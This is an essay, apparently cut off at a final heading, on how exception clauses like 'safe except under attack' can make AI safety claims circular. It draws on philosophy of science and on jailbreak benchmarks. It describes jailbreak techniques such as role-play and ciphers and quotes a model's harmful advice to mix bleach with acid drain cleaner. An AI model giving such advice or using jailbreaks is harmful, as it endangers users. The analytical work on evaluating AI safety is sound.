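# Circularly defined exceptions in AI safety claims

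## How an exception can empty a safety claim

Developers rarely promise that an AI system is safe in all circumstances. They usually add an exception, as in "this model is safe except under adversarial attack". An exception can be reasonable, just as a lock can be good even if a locksmith with a drill can get through it. But if the system's failure is the only evidence that an attack took place, the exception is circular, and no failure can count against the claim. Philosophers of science discuss a similar problem with laws that hold "other things being equal".

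The model in such a claim is usually a language model, a program that is trained on large amounts of text and writes an answer to the text a user sends, called the prompt. A safety standard is a rule for which answers are acceptable, and a failure is an answer that breaks it. The exception clause is the phrase "except under adversarial attack", and the exception class is the set of cases it removes from the promise. In everyday use, an adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave. One common kind is the jailbreak attempt, a prompt altered by some stated technique to get past the model's refusals, whether or not it succeeds.

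Suppose a user writes, "How do I clear a blocked drain? Skip the warnings." The model recommends pouring bleach on top of an acid drain cleaner, which produces chlorine gas. Everyone agrees that the answer breaks the safety standard. The user says this makes the developer's claim false. The developer says the claim still holds because "skip the warnings" was an attempt to remove the model's safeguards, which makes it an attack. The user objects that many people write "skip the warnings" because they are in a hurry. The developer replies that the model handles ordinary requests properly, so this one cannot have been ordinary. The developer is now using the failure as evidence of an attack, since nobody would have called the same request an attack if the model had suggested a plunger.

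### The form of the claim

Let x stand for a case, meaning one prompt or one conversation put to the system, and let E stand for the exception class. The claim then has this form:

For every case x outside E, the system is safe on x.

Now define E as the set of cases on which the system is not safe. Two lines show what becomes of the claim:

1. A case x lies outside E exactly when the system is safe on x.
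2. So the claim says: for every case x on which the system is safe, the system is safe on x.

The claim that a system is safe except in a set of cases E is true of every system if E is defined as the cases where the system is unsafe. It is true even of a system that gives dangerous advice in reply to every prompt, because all its cases fall into E. Replacing "safe" with another property makes no difference, since "the model answers in French except where it does not" is also true of every model. In formal verification, the field that uses mathematics to prove that hardware or software meets a specification, this problem is called vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) describes a standard definition, under which part of a specification is vacuous if replacing it with anything else leaves the verification result unchanged.

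A circular safety claim also falls outside the practice of assurance. The ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary standard *Systems and software engineering* (2025) treats claims, and their support by argument and evidence, as the essential concepts of assurance. Logic alone supports a circular claim, so evidence can't strengthen or weaken it. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* points out that observation can show that a system is insecure but can never show that an arbitrary system is secure. A circular exception makes this problem worse, because observation can no longer show that the claim is false either.

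The triviality comes from how one identifies the members of E, not from which cases are in it. Preconditions in programming theory illustrate this. A precondition is a condition on the input under which a programmer promises a certain result. Williams College's *Reasoning About Code, Part 1* gives a program that squares a number x, with the precondition that x is not zero and the promise that the result is greater than zero. That precondition happens to be the weakest possible one, meaning that it covers every input for which the promise comes true. By a rule in University of Scranton's *SE 504 Formal Methods and Models*, a promise of this kind holds exactly when its precondition implies the weakest one. So for any program, however bad, the promise holds under that program's weakest precondition.

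For the squaring program, "x is not zero" and "x is an input for which the result comes out positive" cover the same numbers. But if the programmer makes a mistake and the program cubes x instead, the input −2 gives −8. This visibly breaks the promise under the first wording, but under the second the promise remains true because −2 is no longer a covered input. The first wording supplies an independent criterion, which is a rule that determines whether a case belongs to the exception class without using the system's output on that case.

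### Ten conversations and two systems

In a hypothetical test, two systems, A and B, each receive the same ten prompts. Prompts 1 to 8 are plain requests. Prompt 9 puts its request inside a role-play and prompt 10 writes its request in a cipher, both known jailbreak techniques. System A fails only on prompt 10. System B fails on prompts 1 to 9 and gives a safe answer to prompt 10, perhaps because it could not read the cipher.

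The circular exception puts every prompt the system got wrong into E. A person applying the independent exception sees only the prompts, and puts only prompts 9 and 10 into E.

| Exception | System | Cases in E | Cases covered | Failures among covered cases | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | A | 1 | 9 | 0 | true |
| Circular | B | 9 | 1 | 0 | true |
| Independent | A | 2 | 8 | 0 | true |
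| Independent | B | 2 | 8 | 8 | false |

The circular claim is true of both systems, so a buyer who heard only that claim would have no reason to prefer A. The claim with the independent exception is true of A and false of the other system. But if A's single failure had come on prompt 4, that claim would be false of A too, although A would still have failed only once in ten.

Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran a real comparison with this structure for the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons. They gave eight language models 264 prompts with hazardous requests, first as written and then altered with known jailbreak techniques. They classed a prompt as an attack based only on whether it had been altered, and judged whether an answer was unsafe by a separate written standard, which asks if the answer treats the hazardous act as acceptable and if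 it gives usable help. The models answered unsafely 11.08% of the time without an attack and 18.65% of the time under attack.

Neither figure could have come from a circular definition. If "attack" meant "prompt on which the model failed", the rates would be 0% and 100% for any model. Three of the eight models failed less often under attack than without it, which would be impossible under a circular definition. The exact rates call for some caution because an automated judge scored the answers and tended to mark safe ones as unsafe. The prompts were also deliberately hazardous, so the rates are a poor guide to everyday use. Still, the figures can test a claim that someone might actually make, that "these models are safe except under jailbreak techniques". Read strictly, this is false of the group, since about one in nine answers to unaltered prompts broke the standard.

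### Three routes to a circular exception

Sometimes an exception is explicitly defined by the model's failure. The definition "An adversarial prompt is any prompt that causes the model to produce unsafe output" is circular, and a careful reader can notice this without any data. The circularity is harder to notice when a verb implies the failure. If the exception covers prompts that "bypass", "defeat" or "trick" the safeguards, it covers only prompts that succeeded. A prompt that used the same technique but was refused falls outside the exception.

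A sound definition can also become circular in use if nobody applies it until a failure occurs. Suppose the exception covers "prompts in which the user misrepresents who they are", a definition that doesn't mention failure. A user who says they are a nurse receives a harmful answer. The developer's reviewers read the conversation, doubt the user, and classify the case as an attack. Another user said the same thing in nearly the same words and received a safe answer, and no reviewer read that conversation. To test the claim that a model is "safe on every case outside E", where E is the exception, a developer needs to check only the failures, because a safe answer cannot refute the claim. If the definition is as clear as "the prompt contains a cipher", applying it only after failures doesn't weaken that claim. But if the definition requires judgment, reviewers who already know that the answer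 was harmful can end up applying the exception because of the failure. Applying the exception only after failures also leaves the number of cases in it unknown, and therefore the failure rate among the cases outside it.

The term may also have no definition, leaving the developer to decide case by case what it covers. The developer might put one failure in the exception class because the prompt was unusually long, another because it was framed as fiction, and a third because the user kept asking after a refusal. These reasons don't add up to a definition, however sensible each one sounds, because long prompts, fiction and persistence also occur in many conversations that end well, and the developer doesn't call those attacks. The only thing the listed cases have in common is that the system failed. Companies could interpret terms such as "misuse" in their public statements in the same way.

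This can happen without bad faith. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) examined automatic checks on the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps. In their own catalogue of such tasks, they found 47 checks, in code that had passed review and shipped, that could pass even when the thing they were meant to check was missing. One check was meant to catch invented legal citations. Its programmers had built its search pattern from the same list of genuine references it used for validation, so it examined only citations that already looked genuine and skipped invented cases in unfamiliar law reporters. The count covers one team's code and is not an estimate for the industry, but it shows how easily competent people can make what gets examined depend on the answer.

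### Vague, wide and false claims

A circular exception is easily confused with a vague one. *Vagueness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a term as vague insofar as it has borderline cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which a count will settle, with "Mary has many siblings", which may stay unclear after the count. "Attack" is vague in this sense, since someone who rephrases a refused question three times may or may not be attacking. But a vague word usually has clear cases on both sides. On any reasonable reading, a plain question about drains, with no remark about warnings, is not an attack, so a harmful answer to it refutes the claim.

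A circular exception can be precise, because once the judges have scored an answer, there is no doubt whether the case belongs to the exception class. Making the safety standard more precise therefore doesn't remove the circularity. Vagueness and circularity often occur together, however, because a reviewer who knows the outcome has the most freedom in classifying borderline cases.

The claim "this model is safe except on prompts longer than four words" has an exception that anyone can apply before the model answers, and one harmful reply to "How do magnets work?" would refute it. But the claim covers almost none of the prompts people type. Widening an exception never makes a true claim false, because it only shrinks the set of cases the claim covers. The University of Scranton course calls this rule strengthening the precondition. A developer who wants above all to avoid being wrong therefore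 always has a reason to widen the exception.

If an exception is wide enough, it leaves nothing to test. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example of the specification "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", which a system satisfies vacuously if no request ever arrives. They quote researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* distinguishes vacuous specifications from valid ones, which are true of every system. The circular claim is valid in this sense. A claim with a very wide exception is more like the specification about requests that never arrive. Unlike the circular claim, it can start to matter if usage changes. For example, if users begin to send four-word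 prompts, the developer may have to answer for the results.

Finally, a claim can be well defined, reasonably narrow and false. "Safe except on prompts in cipher" was false of system B in the ten conversations, as eight plain prompts proved. The claim could at least be corrected, although people tend to regard a false claim as the worst outcome. A circular claim in its place would have been true without any change in the system's answers.

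### Why an empty claim still reassures

Listeners may not notice that "safe except under attack" can amount to "safe wherever it is safe", because they expect speakers to be informative. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers are expected to follow certain maxims, one of which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* summarizes it, is to be as informative as is required. A listener who assumes that the developer is following this maxim will look for an informative reading and easily find one. The listener will picture an attack as a skilled stranger working hard to break the system, and conclude that the claim covers ordinary people with ordinary questions. That would be a substantial promise, but the developer has not made it.

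Experiments on circular explanations support the same conclusion. A classic example of such an explanation, discussed by Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), is that opium induces sleep because of its "dormitive virtue", which is only a label for that tendency. Hemmatian, Chan and Sloman (2020), in *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, found that people rate common diagnostic labels as better explanations even when the explanation is circular. Mental health professionals showed the same effect, although they tended to find all the uninformative explanations unsatisfactory. "Attack" and "jailbreak" are common labels among people who work on AI, so expertise may protect them less than one would hope from accepting circular explanations that use these labels.

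In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo investigated why jargon makes circular explanations more satisfying, using nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One circular explanation was, in effect, that crushed candy gives off light because someone crushed it. Adding technical phrases about colliding leptons and electromagnetic waves made circular explanations more satisfying by about 0.7 of a point on the rating scale, but did not do this for complete explanations. Invented words also worked, so participants cannot have been learning anything from the terms. They assumed that the unfamiliar words filled a gap they would otherwise have noticed.

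These experiments tested explanations and diagnoses, so applying the result to safety claims is an inference, though a fairly natural one. They also suggest a remedy. The advantage of jargon shrank after participants tried to answer a follow-up question that required a complete explanation. For the claim about attacks, a similar test is to ask the developer, before the model has replied, whether "How do I clear a blocked drain? Skip the warnings" counts as an attack.

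## How philosophers of science tell an informative exception from an excuse

Scientists also make general claims that they expect to have exceptions. An economist may hold that when demand for a product rises and supply stays the same, the price goes up, "other things being equal". Philosophers call such a claim a *ceteris paribus* law, from the Latin for that phrase. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) traces the phrase in economics back to 1295, but philosophers have argued intensely about it only since the 1980s. They disagree about whether a law's counterexamples can be excused without making the law trivially true, and the same question arises for the claim that an AI system is "safe except under attack".

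### Lange's dilemma

The law about prices is false if read strictly. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, mention several ways demand could rise without the price following. For instance, sellers might not know about the demand, or a natural disaster might disrupt the market. The economist could write these into the law as exceptions, but somebody could always think of another. The economist might then settle for "unless something interferes". But if "interferes" covers whatever stops the price from rising, the law now means that the price will rise unless it doesn't.

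The philosopher Marc Lange put this as a dilemma in 1993: many of the claims we accept as laws, including some in physics, are either false or empty. For example, a heated metal bar expands in proportion to its change in temperature, but not if someone is hammering on its ends.

Lange credited the dilemma to the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who had written about such provisos five years earlier. Earman and Roberts think this misreads Hempel, whose main example was using Newton's theory to predict how planets move. The prediction requires assuming that only gravity acts on the planets, which rules out everything from friction to the influence of angels. Yet Hempel could state this assumption completely in one sentence, by requiring that the total force on each body equal the gravitational force on it. An exception can therefore be exact even if it covers endlessly many cases.

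The Stanford Encyclopedia separates definite exceptions from indefinite ones. A definite exception specifies the interfering factors, so anyone can write the law in full as "if A and C, then B", where C rules those factors out. An indefinite exception rules out all interfering factors, whatever they may be. "Birds can fly, other things being equal" has an indefinite exception, because a list that covers penguins and broken wings will still leave something out, such as oil on the feathers. "Safe except on prompts in cipher" has a definite exception, while "safe except under adversarial attack" has an indefinite one if the developer doesn't specify what counts as an attack.

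An indefinite exception may be shorthand. Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002) suggest that "ceteris paribus" in scientific work serves to point to more respectable claims. On that view, a developer may use the short phrase in a product announcement as long as a longer, testable version exists and the developer will produce it on request.

### The runner and the sea god

Lange describes a woman who says she can run a four-minute mile. She fails, and explains that she meant "except on this track". After the next failure she adds "except on sunny Tuesdays in March". Both provisos are definite, since anyone can check whether they apply, but listeners soon realize that she will never admit to having committed herself to anything.

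In a later version, from *Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange 2002), a runner called Jones gives his exceptions in advance: a muddy track, an injured leg, "or something like that". Jones then fails on a good track and in good health, and blames the race being held on the third Sunday in March. Mud and injuries slow a runner down, so it is fairly clear what else would be like them. A strong headwind would have been a fair excuse, although Jones hadn't listed it. The date is not relevantly like them, and Lange concludes that Jones no longer attaches any definite meaning to his exception.

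Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories must risk refutation, described an explanation with a related fault. Bamford (1989) quotes it at length in *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation*. Someone asks why the sea is so rough today and is told that Neptune is very angry. When asked for evidence of the anger, the other speaker points to the rough sea. Popper called the explanation almost circular because its only evidence is the fact it is supposed to explain. He demanded independent tests, which require an explanation to have testable consequences other than that fact. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he no longer counted a theory as scientific if its defenders permanently protected it with untestable additions.

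The developer who treated the harmful answer about drain cleaner as proof of an attack was reasoning in the same way.

Bamford objects that Popper's dialogue isn't strictly circular. The speaker offers the sea's roughness as evidence of Neptune's anger, but not the anger as evidence of the roughness, which both people can see for themselves. Nobody finds it circular to explain broken china on the kitchen floor by somebody's fit of anger. Bamford adds that the explanation is testable. Neptune can't be angry and calm at the same time, so a sea that is rough in one place and smooth in another would count against the explanation.

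Bamford seems right about the logic, and his point helps to separate two meanings a developer might give "attack". If it means "whatever makes the model fail", no evidence could show that the user was not attacking. If it means a deliberate attempt to get past the safeguards, the developer has made a claim about the user's intentions that could be false. The user's other messages might support that claim, or might show that the user was a plumber in a hurry. The exception becomes an excuse if the developer never reads those messages, or reads them, finds that the user had no such intention, and still calls the case an attack.

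### Two unseen planets

A hypothesis can be respectable even if someone proposed it only to rescue a theory. In the first half of the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet farther out was pulling on Uranus. As Mayer (2012) points out, this was more than an excuse because astronomers could test it by looking for the planet, without assuming that Newton's laws were true. Johann Galle searched near the position Le Verrier had calculated, from Berlin in 1846, and found Neptune. Bamford notes that the search and confirmation took only a few hours of routine work on two successive evenings.

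Le Verrier later tried the same solution for Mercury, whose orbit was also drifting slightly from the predicted one. In 1859 he proposed that unseen matter, perhaps a planet, was circling closer to the Sun. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and looked for it for decades without a confirmed sighting. They could have kept making excuses, such as that a cloud of dust hid the planet, as the scientists do in a story the philosopher Imre Lakatos made up about such a case. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's drift without any extra planet, so this time the fault was in Newton's law.

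The Neptune and Vulcan proposals had much the same form, and Le Verrier had a hand in both. Before anyone searched, neither was more of an excuse than the other. The Vulcan hypothesis had the merit that astronomers could look for the planet and not find it. A developer's claim that an attack caused a failure has similar merit if a search for evidence of the attack could find nothing and the developer would then count the failure against the safety claim.

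### Pietroski and Rey's condition

In 1995 the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey made independent evidence a condition on the law itself. They compared the phrase "other things being equal" to a check, because whoever states the law promises to be able to explain every counterexample by citing something independent of the law. If they can't keep that promise, the phrase was worthless from the start.

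Take a law of the form "other things being equal, As are Bs". Slightly simplified, Pietroski and Rey count it as true and not empty if it meets three requirements:

1. A and B are the kind of properties that can appear in laws, which excludes properties that someone has cobbled together for the purpose.
2. Every A is either a B, or there is a factor that explains why it isn't, and there is evidence for this factor besides the counterexample.
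3. In at least one actual case, the law helps to explain why an A is a B, or such a factor explains why an A is not.

The second requirement matters most. In Earman and Roberts's formulation, the factor must explain some further fact that neither follows logically from the counterexample nor results from it. Suppose that demand for bread rises but the price stays the same, and an economist blames a legal limit on bread prices. The limit also explains why a baker who overcharged last year had to pay a fine, so the economist did not invent it to save the economic law.

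This condition works well for the earlier cases. The planet Neptune explains both the path of Uranus and the point of light in Galle's telescope. The anger of the god Neptune explains the rough sea, but the speaker has no other evidence that the god is angry. Jones has excellent evidence that the race was on the third Sunday in March, but the date doesn't explain why he ran slowly.

### Why spherical bodies conduct electricity

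Earman and Roberts offer "other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity" as a counterexample to the condition itself. A steel ball fits this law. A glass marble doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and also explains other facts about it, such as how it responds to heat. The marble is therefore an excused exception, and so is every rubber ball and wooden globe. The law meets all three requirements even though being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity.

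The condition requires an explanation for each A that is not a B, but it doesn't require that being A be relevant to being B. One could add this as a fourth requirement. Earman and Roberts doubt this would help, because they think we understand this kind of relevance through our notion of a law. An account of laws that relied on it would then be circular.

Gerhard Schurz, another philosopher of science, proved that the trouble is general. Choose any property B for which both having it and lacking it always have a definite cause, one that people can identify without relying on the effect. Choose any property A that neither guarantees B nor rules it out. Both properties should be of the ordinary kind that the first requirement allows. The reasoning then goes roughly like this:

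1. Take any A that is not a B. By assumption something caused this, so there is a condition C such that no A that meets C is a B.
2. People can identify C without relying on the counterexample, so C explains the counterexample in the way the second requirement demands.
3. The same goes for every other A that is not a B, so the law meets the second requirement. It meets the third as well, because C explains at least one actual case.
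4. Therefore "other things being equal, As are Bs" passes.

The argument doesn't use a connection between A and B. It still works if we swap "B" and "not B", so "other things being equal, spherical bodies do not conduct electricity" passes too. The steel ball is then the exception, and its metallic structure explains why it conducts. Schurz's own example of a law that passes is that if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo.

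Schurz called such laws almost empty because whoever states one is committed only to the view that something identifiable determines whether each A is a B. That view is about causes in general and has little to do with As. It also makes the condition too strict in fields that deal with chance. As far as physicists can tell, nothing determines when a radioactive atom decays, so the condition would reject laws about decay for the wrong reason.

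### From spheres to prompts

In the hypothetical test of ten prompts, system B failed on nine and gave a safe answer only to the one in cipher. Consider the claim that system B answers safely, other things being equal. Its developer finds that the nine prompts it failed on were all in readable English. Anyone can confirm this from the prompts alone. The readable English helps to explain the failures, since a system that can't read a request is unlikely to give dangerous instructions in reply. It also explains why the answers were on topic. The claim would therefore meet Pietroski and Rey's condition, even though the system failed nine times out of ten.

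Developers can nearly always find a feature of the prompt that contributed to a failure. A language model computes its answer from the prompt, so some change to the prompt would usually have produced a different answer. Many systems also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a safe answer one time and a harmful one the next. No feature of the prompt then fully determines the failure, but the developer can still point to features that made it more likely. Finding the cause of a failure helps whoever has to repair the system, but it can't show that the failure was an exception, because ordinary failures have causes too. The words "skip the warnings" may well have caused the answer about bleach and drain cleaner, but that doesn't make them an attack.

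The developer therefore has to define the exception class before seeing how the system performs on the cases in it. A developer who announces in advance that the claim excludes "prompts in readable English" must exclude every such prompt, including those that get safe answers, and any buyer can see how little the claim still covers. The developer may still use earlier failures to decide which class to exclude. The psychologist Paul Meehl defended the law of effect, a law about how rewards strengthen behavior, on similar grounds.

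Fixing the class of exceptions in advance is still not enough. Suppose someone lists every material that does not conduct and claims that all spherical bodies conduct except those made of the listed materials. The exception is now definite and the claim is true, but the shape still doesn't explain why the bodies conduct. "System B is safe except on prompts in readable English" has the same weakness. The claim might pass every test with ciphers, but the system is safe on ciphers only because it can't read them, and an upgrade that taught it to could make it unsafe. A buyer who assumes that safety training produced the good results would be wrong. The developer needs to explain the safe answers as well as the harmful ones.

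Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, argues that scientists who state a causal law usually have a particular mechanism in mind, even if they don't yet know how it works. "Ravens are black" is about the way ravens naturally get their color, so bleaching a raven does not refute it. "Other things being equal" then limits the law to cases where nothing interferes with the mechanism or undoes its effect. For a safety claim, the mechanism might be whatever a model acquired in training that leads it to refuse dangerous requests. An attack would be an input that interferes with that mechanism.

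This explains how an exception can have a definite meaning before anyone can list what falls under it. But Strevens accepts that scientists will often be unable to tell whether the conditions for their law hold in a given case. That may be acceptable to a scientist who is still exploring a mechanism, but a hospital deciding whether to use a model needs to know which of its own cases the claim covers. If a harmful answer is the only sign that something interfered with the mechanism, the exception is circular again. Strevens also raises the possibility that scientists are so confused that they pick out no mechanism at all, as happened with phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. A developer who has no idea why a model refuses dangerous requests runs the same risk.

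### Exceptions that nobody has listed

Lange thinks it is a mistake to demand a complete list of exceptions. He uses the law of definite proportions, which says that a chemical compound always contains its elements in the same proportions by mass, other things being equal. Ruby is an exception because chromium atoms randomly replace some of its aluminum atoms, so the ratio of chromium to oxygen can differ by a factor of five between samples. Polyoxyethylene is another because its chain-like molecules vary in length. A chemist could word the exception as "unless the compound is like ruby or like polyoxyethylene or something like that".

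A chemist who knows why those two substances are exceptions can apply this loose wording to others. Olivine is like ruby because its magnesium and iron atoms can replace each other. DNA resembles both examples, since some of its parts can replace others and its molecules vary in length. The more official wording, "unless the compound is a network solid or a polymer", is harder to apply to DNA, which is not clearly either one. The loose wording has limits, though. The proportions in a compound also vary if its atoms are different isotopes, which have different masses, but chemists don't count this as falling under the exception.

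On Lange's account, the exception has a definite meaning because chemists can justify calling a factor "disturbing" without first finding out whether the compound obeys the law. Their independent criterion is shared judgment rather than a written rule.

Earman and Roberts worry that shared judgment doesn't guarantee honesty. A whole community could quietly change what it counts as interference as new data come in, as some critics accuse psychoanalysts of doing. Astrologers, too, defend their claims by saying that only trained practitioners can tell when the time of birth affects personality. Earman and Roberts therefore want scientists to state the content of a law before they test it. Lange answers that explicit wording is no guarantee either. Chemists who had written "polymer" could all decide, wrongly, that DNA had been a polymer in their sense all along. The safeguard is that a colleague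 can go back to the standard examples and give reasons against that decision.

Lange is right that writing a criterion down doesn't ensure that people follow it. But an outsider can notice when people depart from a written criterion, while only a trained chemist can notice a change in chemists' unwritten judgment. This matters more for safety claims than for chemistry, because many of the people who rely on safety claims are outsiders.

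AI testers probably share the chemists' practice only in part. They have standard examples of jailbreak attempts, such as role-play and ciphers, and Maple and colleagues could class prompts as attacks or ordinary requests before any model had answered. If someone hid a dangerous request in a crossword puzzle, most testers would probably agree that this was relevantly similar to a cipher. It is much less clear that they would agree on whether a user who asks the same question three times, or who says "skip the warnings", is attempting a jailbreak. Chemists also know why ruby is an exception to the law and can check whether the same reason applies to a new compound. Testers often know only that a technique works, so they have less basis for deciding what else is like it.

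Lange also lets scientists ignore factors that arise too rarely, or have too little effect, to matter for the purposes of the law. A comet that destroyed all life would upset the law of supply, but economists needn't mention it. Ignoring rare factors is risky in a safety claim, because such claims are often supposed to rule out rare harmful answers. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will occur about once a day on average in a system that has a million conversations a day.

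He also allows exceptions for cases outside a science's purpose. Biologists who study islands have a law that relates the number of species to an island's area, and they don't apply it to crowded chicken farms, however common those are. A developer could likewise limit a claim to customer service and leave out laboratory work. That seems fair, provided the developer names the purpose before seeing the failures.

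Kowalenko (2011), in *The epistemology of hedged laws*, uses the research behind a claim to work out what its exception covers. One study found that women who ate nuts almost daily had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who rarely or never did, other things being equal. Kowalenko argues that "other things" here means the factors that the researchers controlled for, such as age, smoking and high blood pressure. Anyone can look these up and test the claim on another group of women. Nuts can also kill people who are allergic to them, but researchers typically remove such cases before they fit their statistical model, using what they already know about allergies rather than who died in the study.

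An AI developer could do the same by tying "other things being equal" to the documented conditions of a particular test. Kowalenko acknowledges that even the critics of ceteris paribus laws would accept such a claim as testable. They deny only that it captures what a genuine ceteris paribus clause means, which needn't matter to a developer. But the claim then covers only the conditions of the test. If the developer later changes those conditions to accommodate a failure, the result is a different claim.

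### "Whatever it takes"

Developers sometimes name the cases a claim covers instead of the exceptions, as in "the model is safe under normal use". The word "normal" can be as empty as "attack". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* describes how the philosopher Crispin Wright dealt with this problem in his work on color. Wright examines the principle that, under standard conditions, an object is red if and only if an observer judges it to be red. If "standard conditions" means "whatever conditions it takes for the observer to judge correctly", the principle is trivially true, and so is the same principle about being square or salty.

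Wright therefore requires that people spell the conditions out in a substantial way. For color, the observer should have normal eyesight and be paying attention, and the light should be like that outdoors at noon on a cloudy summer day. Someone can check all of this without knowing whether the observer's judgment is correct. Wright also requires that the conditions not assume the facts that the judgment is about. This second requirement is hard to meet for shape, because an observer has to look at an object from several sides. The conditions would have to include that the object's shape stays the same in the meantime, which already assumes a fact about its shape.

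A safety claim can break either rule. If "normal use" means whatever use it takes for the model to be safe, the claim is trivial. If it means "use in which the model receives honest questions and gives harmless answers", the claim sounds more substantial, but the definition already requires the answers to be harmless. Wright chose statistically normal conditions over ideal ones, and a developer could do the same by defining "normal use" as the kinds of request that made up 99% of last month's conversations, with the requests sorted into kinds by someone who had not seen the answers. If enough people ask about blocked drains and add "skip the warnings", their question counts as normal use, and an answer that tells them to pour bleach on acid drain cleaner refutes the claim.

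## "Adversarial", "jailbreak" and "misuse" as labels applied after a failure

Whether a buyer learns anything from the claim "safe except under attack" depends on what the speaker means by "attack". Some researchers who study attacks on language models define a jailbreak by how someone made the prompt, and others by what the model answered. Companies that use such words after a public failure often don't define them. In three cases from late 2025 and early 2026, outsiders knew enough about the prompts to ask whether the label fit.

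### Two definitions of a jailbreak

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, describes jailbreaking as a user's attempt to design prompts that elicit objectionable content from a language model. One can write the attacker's task like this:

Find a prompt P such that Judge(M(P), G) = true.

Here M(P) is the model's answer to P, and G is the harmful content the attacker wants. The judge is a person or program that returns "true" if the answer supplies that content. Researchers who search for weaknesses need such a condition to know when the search has succeeded. But the condition doesn't restrict P itself, which could be a page of cipher or a plain question.

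The promise that a model is safe except against jailbreaks is circular if people call a prompt a jailbreak exactly when the judge flags the model's answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, come close to this circularity when they describe jailbreaks as adversarial inputs that "bypass safeguards", since "bypass" implies that the input succeeded.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, keep the prompt and the result apart. Their definition works in four steps:

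1. The attacker starts with a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse.
2. The attacker applies a transformation T to it, which produces the jailbreak prompt.
3. The model answers the jailbreak prompt.
4. A judge compares the answer with the original prompt, and returns "true" if the answer fulfills the malicious intent expressed there.

The judge never sees the altered prompt, because the alteration may have changed the wording too much for anyone to match the intent. The important point for a safety claim is that the jailbreak prompt already exists after step 2, so it is still a jailbreak prompt, though an unsuccessful one, if the model refuses it.

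| Prompt | Answer | Jailbreak, if defined by the response | Jailbreak, if defined by the transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Safe | no | no |
| Plain | Harmful | yes | no |
| Altered | Safe | no | yes |
| Altered | Harmful | yes | yes |

Both definitions count an altered prompt that gets a harmful answer as a jailbreak. Most people think of this case when they hear the word, which may be why the difference between the definitions is easy to miss. A plain prompt that gets a harmful answer is a jailbreak only under the response-based definition, which lets the developer leave it out of the claim. Under the other definition, it is an ordinary failure and refutes the claim.

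The definition by Xu and colleagues is too broad, because T can be any function that turns one prompt into another, including one that only adds "please". In practice, researchers use a list of attacks, and Xu and colleagues tested 13 named ones. The list serves as an independent criterion because anyone can compare a prompt with it before the model answers.

Their first step also refers to the model's behavior, since the original prompt must be one the model would normally refuse. This isn't circular, because it concerns the model's answer to a different prompt, but it makes the exception class vary from model to model. If a model gives dangerous advice in reply to the plain request, no altered version of that request counts as a jailbreak, and the developer is responsible for the model's answers to all of them. The exception is therefore smaller for a model that refuses less, which seems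 fair.

Even careful writers sometimes mix the two meanings. Xu and colleagues sort attacks into seven types by how they work. One type, which includes ciphers, exploits weaknesses of particular models, and they describe it as crafting inputs that "reliably cause unsafe outputs". A cipher prompt that the model refuses belongs to this type by its technique but doesn't fit the description, because it produced no unsafe output. This ambiguity does little harm in a survey, but in a safety claim the developer could choose whichever meaning suited the latest failure.

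### Why attacks on language models have no agreed limits

Researchers who attacked image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows, usually agreed to count an attack only if it changed the picture by less than a small fixed amount. Rando and colleagues explain that this limit made sense because the right answer depends on the picture. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier should answer "dog", so that answer doesn't reveal a weakness.

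Developers want a language model never to give harmful answers, whatever the prompt, so there is no obvious reason to limit how far an attacker may change a prompt. Researchers almost always let the attacker type anything. Rando and colleagues reviewed six areas of research on attacks and found the same difficulty in setting limits in five of them.

Rando and colleagues object to counting every input that leads to harmful content as a valid attack, because this would include a prompt that asks the model to repeat a harmful text contained in the prompt. If the model complies, a judge that looks only at the answer will flag it. But the user already had the text, so the "attack" has revealed no meaningful weakness. They conclude that there is no universal standard for which prompts count as valid or novel attacks.

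The broad definition makes researchers count trivial cases as weaknesses of a model, and it lets developers excuse real failures to buyers. A better safety standard would solve the researchers' problem with the repeated text, for instance by counting an answer as unsafe only if it gives the user help that the prompt did not already contain. It would not help buyers, because the developer could still call every prompt that led to an unsafe answer an attack.

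Rando and colleagues use the word "circularity" for a different problem, that of using one language model to judge whether another has said something harmful. This concerns how people recognize failures rather than which ones they excuse, but the two problems can make each other worse. Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is harmless. If a chatbot replied to a clumsy jailbreak attempt with a harmless joke, such a judge would count the reply as a failure, and a response-based definition would then count the prompt as an attack.

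Without an agreed limit, it is hard to compare one developer's results with another's, but each developer should still state a limit. Maple and colleagues had no universal standard either, but they could say which prompts they had altered. A buyer can evaluate a claim that uses a developer's own limit, as long as the developer has written that limit down.

### Grok's praise of Elon Musk

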